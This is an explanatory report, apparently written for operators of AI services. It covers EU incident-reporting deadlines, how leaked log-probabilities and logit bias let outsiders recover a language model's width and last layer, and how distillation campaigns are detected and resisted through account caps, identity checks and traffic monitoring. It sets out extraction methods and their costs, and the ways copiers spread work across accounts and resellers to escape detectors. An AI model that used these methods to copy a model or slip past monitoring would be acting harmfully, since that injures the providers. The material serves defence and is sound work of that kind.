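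A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The deadlines run from when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty that a flaw has been exploited. Suppose Oxlode sells the app and finds at 15:00 on a Tuesday that a stranger has downloaded its model. The early warning is due by 15:00 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 15:00 on Friday. If Oxlode files the early warning at 19:00 on Tuesday, the EU's reporting website will show the second deadline as 19:00 on Thursday, because it counts 48 hours from the first filing.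 cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) describes this fault and notes that the site doesn't yet record when a company became aware of an exploited flaw. Oxlode should keep its own record of when it became aware and who made the assessment.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users and explain how to protect themselves. *Get Ready*, a law firm's guide (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), points out that this duty has no fixed deadline. If the manufacturer takes too long, the national response team can tell users itself. Reports to authorities usually stay private, so a company that meets every deadline may still leave the public uninformed.

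Other rules cover some of what the Act leaves out. If leaked prompts contain personal data, the EU's data protection law generally requires the company responsible for the data to notify a regulator within 72 hours. NIS2, an EU law on the security of important services, sets reporting deadlines for many cloud companies, which could include Oxlode's vendor. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it, but that chapter is for the most advanced models and would not apply to a firm like Oxlode.

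Some of these rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft of the Digital Omnibus package, lists NIS2, but not the Cyber Resilience Act, among the laws to amend. In June 2026, governments were still discussing how free each country should be to set up its own entry point for incident reports.

The Act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Until then, it requires a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw but not to repair it. From then on, manufacturers will have to provide security updates throughout a product's support period. Those that find a flaw in someone else's component will also have to tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written.

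## Restricting the probabilities an API returns

Some leaks come from features that work as intended, so an operator can't stop them without changing what customers receive. Log-probabilities and logit bias are the best-studied example. Until March 2024, an OpenAI customer could combine the two to calculate part of a model.

### Why a list of logits reveals a model's width

A language model's last step is the multiplication y = Wg(x), where x is the prompt, g(x) is the hidden state, W is the last layer's table of weights, and y is the resulting list of logits. W has one row per token and h columns, where h is the length of the hidden state, which researchers call the model's width.

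Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. To get a token's logit, it multiplies each number in that token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds the results. For "refuse" and prompt A, the logit is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden state (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
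| pay | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| query | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| refuse | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| delay | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| split | 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

A customer who sees only the three columns of logits can work out that column C equals column A plus column B. More prompts would give more columns, but each would be a mixture of A and B, because any hidden state of two numbers is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The rank of a table is the largest number of columns you can pick from it so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the customer has learned the width without seeing W or any hidden state.

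With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, W has about 410 million numbers and takes up 819 megabytes at two bytes each. Each prompt produces a list of 100,000 logits, but after 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts, every further list is a weighted sum of the first 4,096. Someone who wants only the width needs the logits of just slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt.

Computers round their results, so real columns are never exact mixtures. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the columns vary in each independent direction. The values fall sharply after the first h directions, leaving only rounding error. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports a fall of fourteen orders of magnitude at exactly that point in a toy model with a width of 64.

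### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six downloadable models, and for five of them their estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

No commercial API the team knew of returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but a customer could use logit bias to push any other token into the top five. A long series of requests could therefore cover the whole vocabulary. The cost of doing this varied widely among the five OpenAI models that the team had permission to test.

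| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The widely quoted estimate of $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to only one of its two versions. The typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. By comparison, randomly chosen weights were off by about 0.02 in the downloadable models.

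The team measured these errors after aligning its result with the real layer, because the logits alone can't determine W completely. Swapping the two columns of the tiny model's W, along with the two numbers in every hidden state, would leave all the logits the same, and so would many other rearrangements. At a width of 4,096, this leaves up to 4,096 × 4,096 numbers undetermined, or about 17 million of the 410 million.

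The method stops at the last layer because earlier layers contain non-linear steps. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. If it is applied to 3 and −3 separately, the results add up to 3, but if it is applied to their sum, the result is 0. A mixture of inputs therefore no longer produces the same mixture of outputs, so the rank argument fails. The team saw no obvious way round this.

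In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson's team used the same argument to estimate a width of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The team collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the values drop between 4,600 and 4,650. It chose 4,096 because developers usually use powers of two, and suggested that corrupted outputs had inflated the measurement. That may be right, but a width of 4,608, which Google's Gemma 2 27B has, would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs. The team's estimate that the model uses about 7 billion weights for each token also depends on the width being 4,096.

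### Noticing when a model has changed

The same leak can help customers detect unannounced changes to a model. According to *LLMbench* (2026), providers often update a model's weights and filters without publishing full details, even when its name stays the same. If Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, had built its service on someone else's model, such an update could change which claims it paid.

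Finlayson's team pointed out that the set of all mixtures a model can produce works as a signature. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. A completely new signature suggests the provider has retrained the whole model. In a test on saved versions of a small Pythia model, an output matched the signature of the version that produced it, but not those of the versions saved just before and after.

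The team estimated that collecting the signature of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between about $400 and $2,700, depending on how consistent the API's numbers were. The team did not catch a commercial provider silently updating a model, so the method's practical value is less certain. The signature could also reveal a company that sells access to an open-weight model in violation of the model's licence, though the company could avoid detection with a little fine-tuning.

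Finlayson's team concluded that providers didn't need to change their APIs, because knowing the width doesn't let a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues were more worried about later attacks that might build on a recovered layer. Two years later, the public research better supports the Finlayson team's view of the danger, since nobody has shown a serious attack on a commercial model that depends on knowing its last layer.

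### What customers do with log-probabilities

Log-probabilities are most useful to customers who need to know how sure a model is. If Oxlode's model gives "pay" a probability of 80 per cent on 1,000 claims, and human adjusters would pay about 800 of them, the model is well calibrated at that level. Brokers can then trust the threshold at which they send claims to a person. Without log-probabilities, a broker could ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests for closed models. The broker would need about 250 requests instead of one to measure a probability of 80 per cent to within five points, with 95 per cent confidence.

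An API can return a short list of probabilities without harming customers who use it to classify text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared yes/no scores based on the full list with scores based on the top 20 probabilities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest difference was less than 0.0001.

Some research needs more scores than restricted APIs return. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, a 2026 study of what influences AI agents' choices, required scores for words the researchers had picked, but closed APIs gave scores only for words the model had generated. The researchers had to use a weaker yes/no test for closed models, and could run it on only two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other closed services they tried rejected the request or returned no usable scores.

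Customers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested this on models that grade other models' answers. The prompt included a warning against overconfidence and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. Compared with a simpler request for a confidence score, it reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error (the typical gap between its confidence and how often it was right) from 12.7 to 9.1 per cent without lowering its accuracy. It lowered the older GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4 points.

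On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, scores from stated confidence also performed better than scores from log-probabilities on tasks where human graders disagreed. Losing log-probabilities therefore matters less to people who use recent models as graders. But the direct comparison covered only four GPT models and one set of summaries, and customers have to pay for the extra text used to argue both sides.

### Comparing the fixes

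The estimates in this table come from Carlini and colleagues' paper and refer to the methods known in 2024.

| Change to the service | Effect on recovering the last layer | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Steering a model without fine-tuning it, and forcing answers into a fixed set of words |
| Remove log-probabilities but keep logit bias | About ten times the cost | Confidence scores, fine-grained classification and some audits |
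| Allow either feature, but never both in one request | About ten times the cost | Confidence scores for answers that the customer has constrained |
| Return one log-probability instead of five | About four times as many requests, with less precise results | Comparisons between possible answers |
| Add noise or round the numbers | Less accurate results, depending on the amount | Exact and comparable scores |
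| Change the last layer's design | Prevents recovery or disguises the width | No features, but the service may cost more to run |

OpenAI and Google both restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI also stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. Few customers lost anything they relied on. But a tenfold increase in the attack's $2,000 cost would bring it to only $20,000, which a rival developer could easily afford, so this fix makes sense mainly because the model's last layer isn't worth much.

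Removing logit bias protects the model better but takes more functionality away from customers. A provider can restore some of it with a block-list, which is a list of tokens the model must not produce. Oxlode could use a block-list to keep a word out of its letters, but not to make a word slightly less likely. Anthropic never offered logit bias, so the 2024 method didn't work on Claude.

Noise works only if the server adds the same noise whenever it receives the same prompt. If the noise changed each time, an attacker could repeat the request and average it out. Carlini and colleagues simulated repeatable noise and found, as expected, that adding more made the copy of the layer less accurate but also made the scores less useful.

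Rounding would suit many customers, since a broker who sends a claim to a person when the probability is below 60 per cent doesn't need decimals. It would also hide most of the vocabulary, because nearly every token has a probability close to zero. But a customer who can still use logit bias can raise a hidden token's probability until it shows, so rounding shouldn't be the only protection. The team didn't test how well rounding works. They stored a model's weights at lower precision, which didn't affect recovery of the width, but they didn't round the numbers the model returned.

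Changing the design can make the model much larger. One proposal adds an extra layer, wider than the vocabulary, followed by a non-linear step. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the final table would need more than 10 billion numbers, which is more than Oxlode's entire model has. A less demanding version adds small random contributions that make the model look wider than it is. The team used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

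A company with a single task has an easier option. Oxlode's server could return only the probabilities for "pay", "query" and "refuse", scaled to add up to 100 per cent. However many claims a broker sent, a table with three rows could never have a rank above 3, so it could not reveal a width of 4,096. Brokers would still get the numbers they use. Oxlode would have to set the list itself and turn off logit bias, because brokers who could choose new words for each request could eventually cover the vocabulary. A general-purpose provider can't do this so easily, since its customers want different labels.

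### What the main APIs return in 2026

Hsiao compiled a list of what individual models return, up to March 2026.

| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 tokens at each position |
| o1 and GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Up to 5, depending on settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

Other sources describe Gemini differently. *LLMbench* reports that version 2.0 and later models return usable log-probabilities, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives a documented maximum of 20 for both Google's and OpenAI's APIs. Both describe whole APIs or model families, so Hsiao's list is probably more reliable for a particular model. Access can also depend on which service is used to reach the model. The method in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*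 (2026) needs log-probabilities and had to use Gemini through Google's Vertex AI cloud service, because the ordinary Gemini API didn't return them.

Hsiao's list ends before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page with an example for GPT-6.2 Astra, support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A customer who depends on log-probabilities should therefore test each new model before switching to it.

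Fear of copying may not explain the later withdrawals. On OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer asked OpenAI to bring log-probabilities back for confidence scoring. A reply traced their absence to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released six months after the company responded to Carlini's team. The change may have more to do with how reasoning models work, or with hiding their reasoning traces, than with protecting the last layer.

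Smaller operators need to check their own servers. *Echoes within the Reasoning* lists vLLM, SGLang and other common serving programs as able to return log-probabilities, so Oxlode's hosting vendor might be offering a feature Oxlode never meant to sell. The vendor can check by requesting log-probabilities and logit bias with an ordinary broker's key.

### What later research has changed

Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias now looks like a weaker defense than it did in 2024. Earlier methods could recover the logits only up to one constant added to all of them. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding can reveal that constant. Large numbers round more coarsely than small ones, so the size of the original logits can change which token wins after the same bias is added. An outsider can use this to learn about the logits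 even if the API returns only text.

Chen and Gong recovered original logits for all 128 test prompts on each of three serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They separately recovered the whole last layer of a small model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to the usual rearrangements. The basic method assumes that the server always picks the highest-scoring token and computes the same scores each time, which a busy commercial service may not do. They propose that the server subtract the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. In their tests, this closed the new leak without changing the model's choices, but a customer can still use logit bias to work out the differences between logits.

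Removing logit bias doesn't completely hide a model's width either. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated width from an API that returns only the log-probability of each token it generates. Across 32 open-weight models, their estimates were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four. They also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, with average errors of up to about 53 per cent for models with at least 3 billion weights. Withholding log-probabilities would block their width estimate but would not hide response times.

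This method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 one and typically needs about 400 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would be $400,000 for a rough estimate of one dimension. Few competitors would pay that much, especially since another method, which Ellis and colleagues cite, estimates a model's size just by asking it obscure factual questions. Ellis and colleagues tested only models whose details were public, none with more than 30 billion weights.

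Researchers have also combined leaked logits with distillation, which could produce a working copy of a model instead of a single layer. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recovered the last layer of distilGPT-2, a model with about 81 million weights, from fewer than 10,000 queries. They kept that layer fixed in a student model and trained the other layers to match the teacher's outputs. The process took less than 24 hours of graphics-processor time. A student the same size as its teacher scored 7.3 per cent worse on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

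The experiment is weak evidence about commercial services. It assumes an API that returns more unrounded logits per request than the model's width, which is 768 for distilGPT-2, but the longest lists in Hsiao's table have 20 entries. The teacher's perplexity was 1,826, which means it was about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 1,826 options. DistilGPT-2 normally does far better, so something was probably wrong with the test. Gharami and colleagues also didn't train a student without the recovered layer, so they can't show how much the leak helped.

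Full lists of probabilities can still make distillation more efficient, because the student model learns from the probability the teacher model assigned to every word, as well as from the word it produced. But copiers don't need these lists, since Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns against Claude, which has never returned log-probabilities.

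## Limiting use, checking identity and monitoring traffic

Someone who copies a model by training another on its ordinary answers needs a lot of them. An operator can limit how many answers each account gets, but this only helps if the copier can't easily open more accounts.

### What a cap on each account can do

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can send in a minute or a day, and a quota restricts its total over a longer period. The three developers that Anthropic accused in February 2026 averaged about 667 exchanges per account (16 million over 24,000 accounts). For the same number of exchanges, they would have needed about 32,000 accounts if Anthropic had capped each one at 500 exchanges, and about 320,000 with a cap of 50. But a legitimate programmer could reach the lower cap in a morning.

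Averages in other campaigns were very different. Lawfare gives figures for one that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) covers two more, which Anthropic reported in September.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | No dates given |
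| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Largest reported by Anthropic, over three months | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 480 |
| Forwarded customer requests, over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

Among the campaigns with known dates, a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have affected only the largest, which would have needed about 17,000 accounts instead of 3,500. In the last campaign, the accounts relayed requests from real customers. Each account sent fewer requests than many honest users do, so no cap could have stopped the campaign without making the service useless to everyone else.

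Caps work better against a copier who has only one account. Suppose the busiest broker at Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, sends 150 claims a day, and Oxlode caps every broker at 300. Someone with a broker's stolen key would need 34 days to collect 10,000 answers, instead of perhaps an afternoon. That gives Oxlode a month to notice and limits the bill. Oxlode signs a contract with each broker, so the thief can't open another 30 accounts.

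To deter model copying, a service that anyone can join has to make accounts expensive. Suppose a rival developer buys 16 million answers at 2 cents each, for $320,000. If each account costs $2 to set up, the 32,000 accounts needed under the cap on answers per account add $64,000, a small expense for such a developer. At $200 per account, they add $6.4 million.

Closing accounts quickly, like setting a low quota, limits how many answers each account can collect. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At the average pace of the largest campaign, an account would collect 40 answers in two hours, and the copier would need almost 3.8 million accounts to match that campaign's total. A rate limit is still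 necessary, because without one the copier could collect a month's worth of answers before the account closed.

### Four ways to make accounts harder to get

Each type of identity check burdens different people. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks also burden the honest students and new companies that use the same routes and have the least time and money for paperwork.

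| Check | Effect on copying | Privacy cost | Burden on small customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment checks, such as a limit on accounts per card | Reveals accounts that share a payment method | Low, since the provider already handles the payment | Low for most, but shuts out people without an accepted card |
| Business verification | Makes each account much more expensive | High if the provider keeps identity documents | High for sole traders, students and new companies |
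| Regional block | Stops direct sign-ups but not purchases through resellers | Low, since it uses network addresses and billing details | Complete loss of official access for people in the region |
| Duties on cloud hosts and resellers | Can expose a campaign spread across several sellers | Moderate, since more companies handle customers' identities | Falls mainly on small resellers, who may raise prices |

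In April 2025, OpenAI introduced business verification for access to some of its advanced models. It asked for a government-issued identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone who wanted 32,000 verified accounts within that time would need documents from 32,000 people. Criminals could get around this with stolen documents, and a provider that stores copies gives them another place to steal from. The provider can reduce that risk by deleting each copy after the check and recording only that the document passed.

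Checking every customer's identity is also expensive. If each check takes 20 minutes of staff time, a million new customers would take about 185 working years. It makes more sense to give unverified accounts a low quota and ask for documents only when a customer wants more. A student who sends 20 prompts a day would never need to show a passport, but someone trying to copy the model would have to verify accounts or open an enormous number of small ones.

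Anthropic's block on China, which also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, didn't keep out the developers that used resellers. It may have made them harder to spot, because a programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude for ordinary work has to use the same kind of reseller as someone copying the model, and resellers can mix the two kinds of traffic.

Duties on hosts and resellers could address this problem more directly. A developer can require resellers by contract to check their customers and label every request with a fixed code for the customer who sent it. The code doesn't have to reveal the customer's name. If one code appears on 50,000 versions of the same prompt, the developer can ask the reseller to investigate. But an unauthorised reseller hasn't signed such a contract, and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe services that strip out identifying data automatically. The developer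 would have to rely on the cloud companies that sell access to those services.

### Signs of copying and their innocent explanations

Anthropic looks for a very large volume of prompts on a few subjects, highly repetitive wording, and content that would be especially useful for training. It says DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and used shared payment methods.

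The three US agencies recommend monitoring for use that is out of proportion to the customer's subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists two more signs from their advisory: shared accounts with logins from several network addresses, and round-the-clock use without the breaks a person would take.

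All of these signs have innocent explanations. A five-person start-up may share one login to save money. A university that tests a model on 10,000 maths problems will send repetitive prompts on one subject. An insurer that moves its overnight claims processing from another provider might have a new account, maximum use on the first day, repetitive prompts and no breaks. Paganini warns that companies with many developers could also trigger false alarms. Several signs together are better evidence than one, but the advantage is smaller when a single legitimate activity would produce all of them.

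Analysing what customers write also puts privacy at risk. Oxlode's brokers send claims that can include names and details of injuries. A program can compare the prompts without showing them to anybody, and staff can check only billing and login records unless they find a reason there to look further.

### Why older detectors fail on text

PRADA (2019) and SEAT (2021) are well-known research detectors that monitor each account separately. PRADA measures how different each new query is from the most similar one the account has already sent. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but artificially generated queries can distort it. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries, because some methods of copying image classifiers send many slightly altered versions of one image.

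Neither PRADA nor SEAT works well on language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested both on text with the detectors' original rules. PRADA flagged 49.0 per cent of copiers and 51.6 per cent of honest users. SEAT flagged 15.0 per cent of copiers and 14.3 per cent of honest users. An alarm from either detector is therefore almost no evidence that an account is copying.

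### Comparing a whole window of traffic

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong propose judges a batch of queries instead of a single query. The batch, called a window, can come from one account or many. Another program first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates a score called maximum mean discrepancy:

score = average similarity among normal queries + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

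Suppose normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. In a window of ordinary traffic, all three averages would be about 0.30, giving a score of 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If a copier's queries have a similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.25 to normal ones, the score is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.30.

The operator sets the threshold for a suspicious score by comparing batches of past honest traffic with each other 1,000 times and choosing a value that 95 per cent of the scores fall below. The detector then compares each new window of traffic with 20 batches of honest queries and averages the scores, so neither step requires examples of copying.

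Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on 14 combinations of copiers' queries and ordinary queries, with 1,500 queries in each window. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of windows containing only ordinary queries, well below the 5 per cent one might expect from the threshold, probably because averaging 20 comparisons removes much of the random variation. The detector flagged every window in which copiers had sent at least a quarter of the queries, 94 per cent of windows when their share was a tenth, and 59 per cent when it was a twentieth.

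The detector needs large windows of queries. In a separate test on five of the combinations, with copiers sending a tenth of the queries, it detected copying in 94 per cent of windows of 1,500 queries but only 5 per cent of windows of 100. An account that sends six queries a day would take 250 days to fill a window of 1,500. The operator can fill it sooner by pooling queries from many accounts, but then an alarm doesn't identify the account responsible.

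The detector also needs a clean record of normal traffic. When copiers' queries made up 5 per cent of that record, the detector wrongly flagged 63 per cent of windows of legitimate traffic. An operator should therefore keep an older copy of the record and check whether the detector's threshold has shifted.

Khilar ran the same kind of test on a public log of people's ChatGPT conversations, with simulated copying campaigns added, and found a much higher error rate. The target was false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, but the actual rate was 11.6 per cent. The detector caught a campaign of maths questions in 60 per cent of weeks and one with a broad mix of questions in only 1 per cent. Liu, Guo and Dong had taken their normal and test queries from the same collections, whereas real users' interests change from week to week.

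### Looking for accounts that act together

Khilar's own detectors summarise the subjects each account asks about and look for groups of accounts that differ from the previous month's traffic in the same way. In the simulations, 50 accounts split about 1,640 queries a week, so none stood out by volume. Detectors that examined accounts individually caught almost nothing. Khilar tested the group detectors on 17 weeks of data that hadn't been used to design them. They caught simple maths campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent.

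These results come from small groups of users in which copiers controlled 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts. When copiers controlled 2.5 per cent or less, no detector had both a low false-alarm rate and good detection. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 copier-controlled accounts would be only 0.05 per cent of the total. Khilar's results therefore don't show that group detection would work on a large commercial service.

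The detectors also could not distinguish copying from testing. Honest groups that ran a standard set of maths questions through 3 or 10 accounts triggered one detector in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as copiers did. Liu and colleagues found in their October benchmark that detectors recognised queries generated from templates but largely missed natural-looking ones.

Forwarded customer requests may be impossible to detect from their content, because real customers wrote them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the use of conversations bought from third parties harder to stop than direct campaigns. A copier who buys old chats may never send the provider a prompt.

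Monitoring can still make copying less productive. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42 per cent of the improvement in maths that an easily detected campaign gave it. But that student lacked the skill at the start. Students that could already do the maths gained as much from natural-looking prompts, and an established AI developer probably has such a model.

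Detection improves when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts, which a shared payment card could reveal. Given 30 per cent of the accounts, Khilar's method identified 96 to 100 per cent of the full set, although Khilar also gave the method the campaign's size and set its thresholds using the test data. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on protecting image generators, treats monitoring as useful for sorting suspected abuse but not enough to prevent copying.

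### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Copiers are rare, so most of the customers that a seemingly accurate detector flags may be honest. For example, suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. If its detector catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones.

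| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22,800 | 99,760 | 122,560 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 9,876,240 | 9,877,440 |
| All accounts | 24,000 | 9,976,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 22,800 of the 122,560 flagged accounts, or about 19 per cent, are fraudulent. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would cut off more than four honest customers for every copier. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the fraudulent share to 70 per cent, but almost 10,000 honest customers would still be flagged. With PRADA's error rates on text, a flagged account would be slightly less likely to be fraudulent than one picked at random.

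Combining separate kinds of evidence helps more. Suppose the provider then checks the flagged accounts for payment methods linked to known fraud, and this check catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 2 per cent of the honest ones. That leaves 18,240 fraudulent accounts and about 2,000 honest ones, so 90 per cent of the remaining accounts are fraudulent. This assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. Checking for round-the-clock use as well as high volume would help much less, because the insurer's overnight processing would trigger both checks.

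A small operator has an easier job. If one of Oxlode's 400 brokers is copying its model, a detector with the same error rates would wrongly flag about four others, and someone could phone all five in an afternoon.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 2 per cent each week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 16 weeks is 28 per cent. In Khilar's tests, about a quarter of 16-week periods without copying produced at least one alarm.

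### From a first alarm to suspension

If only 19 per cent of flagged accounts are guilty, the provider's first response to a flag should do little harm to an honest customer. The provider can take stronger action as it collects more evidence.

1. Review. Ten minutes on each of the 122,560 flagged accounts would take about 11 working years, so staff should start with those that collect the most answers. They can check billing and login records before reading any prompts.

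2. Slow down. The provider can hold the account near its usual volume. An honest customer with steady work will barely notice, while a copier who has just increased its requests will lose most of the extra answers.

3. Verify. The provider asks who the customer is and what the work is for. A university that is testing a model can probably settle the matter with one email.

4. Suspend. This needs evidence from a separate source, such as a payment method that the provider has already linked to a campaign. If a customer reports a stolen key, the provider should block the key immediately and skip the earlier steps.

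The customer should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. The notice should give the general reason and a date for a reply, though it doesn't have to reveal how the detector works. If the provider was wrong, it should restore the account and refund any charges. EU data protection law gives individuals a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, which could help a sole trader but not a company.

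Customers can't appeal against a measure they don't know about. If a company subtly altered its answers to suspected copiers, as the US agencies advise, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and no explanation. Anthropic said in June that its interventions against distillation are visible to the user, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Visibility makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also lets copiers know that Anthropic has noticed them.

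Slowing accounts down can also produce evidence. Khilar simulated a provider that slowed a suspected group at random times and checked whether the group's work moved to other accounts. The test caught every campaign that moved its work this way, but it took twelve weeks and also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 per cent of the time. A provider could use the result to decide whom to question, but it would be poor grounds for suspending them.

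### What Anthropic's measures have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Radar Digital describes this as Anthropic's own estimate of how much of Claude's reasoning known distillers extracted. It excludes any that Anthropic failed to identify. The company also changed how it protects reasoning traces, so the figure doesn't show how much account limits and closures contributed. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new measures.

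Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning now face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, in categories where it estimates the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but some honest customers pay for answers they never receive.

The 0.1 per cent applies to requests, not accounts. If errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 permitted requests would have up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, errors probably cluster among customers with unusual work, so fewer customers are affected but some may be blocked repeatedly. When Anthropic finds that it has wrongly blocked a customer, it should refund them automatically.

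*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. A provider that needs the money has a reason not to investigate its biggest customers closely.

### Sharing warnings between companies

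A campaign that uses several providers at once may look small to each of them. If a copier spreads 24,000 accounts evenly over four providers, each sees only 6,000. Providers are more likely to find the rest if they share indicators, such as network addresses, payment details, or wording that appears in thousands of prompts. The US agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and services that resell several models compare this information. The agencies say copiers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so a warning is most useful if it arrives within hours.

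Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The White House announced plans in April to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems*. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has published figures on how many campaigns this sharing has stopped.

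Competition law limits what rivals can do together. If several large developers agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott, especially if it was building a competing model. Sharing prices, sales plans or full customer lists would also be risky. Companies would be safer sharing technical indicators and deciding separately what to do about their own customers.

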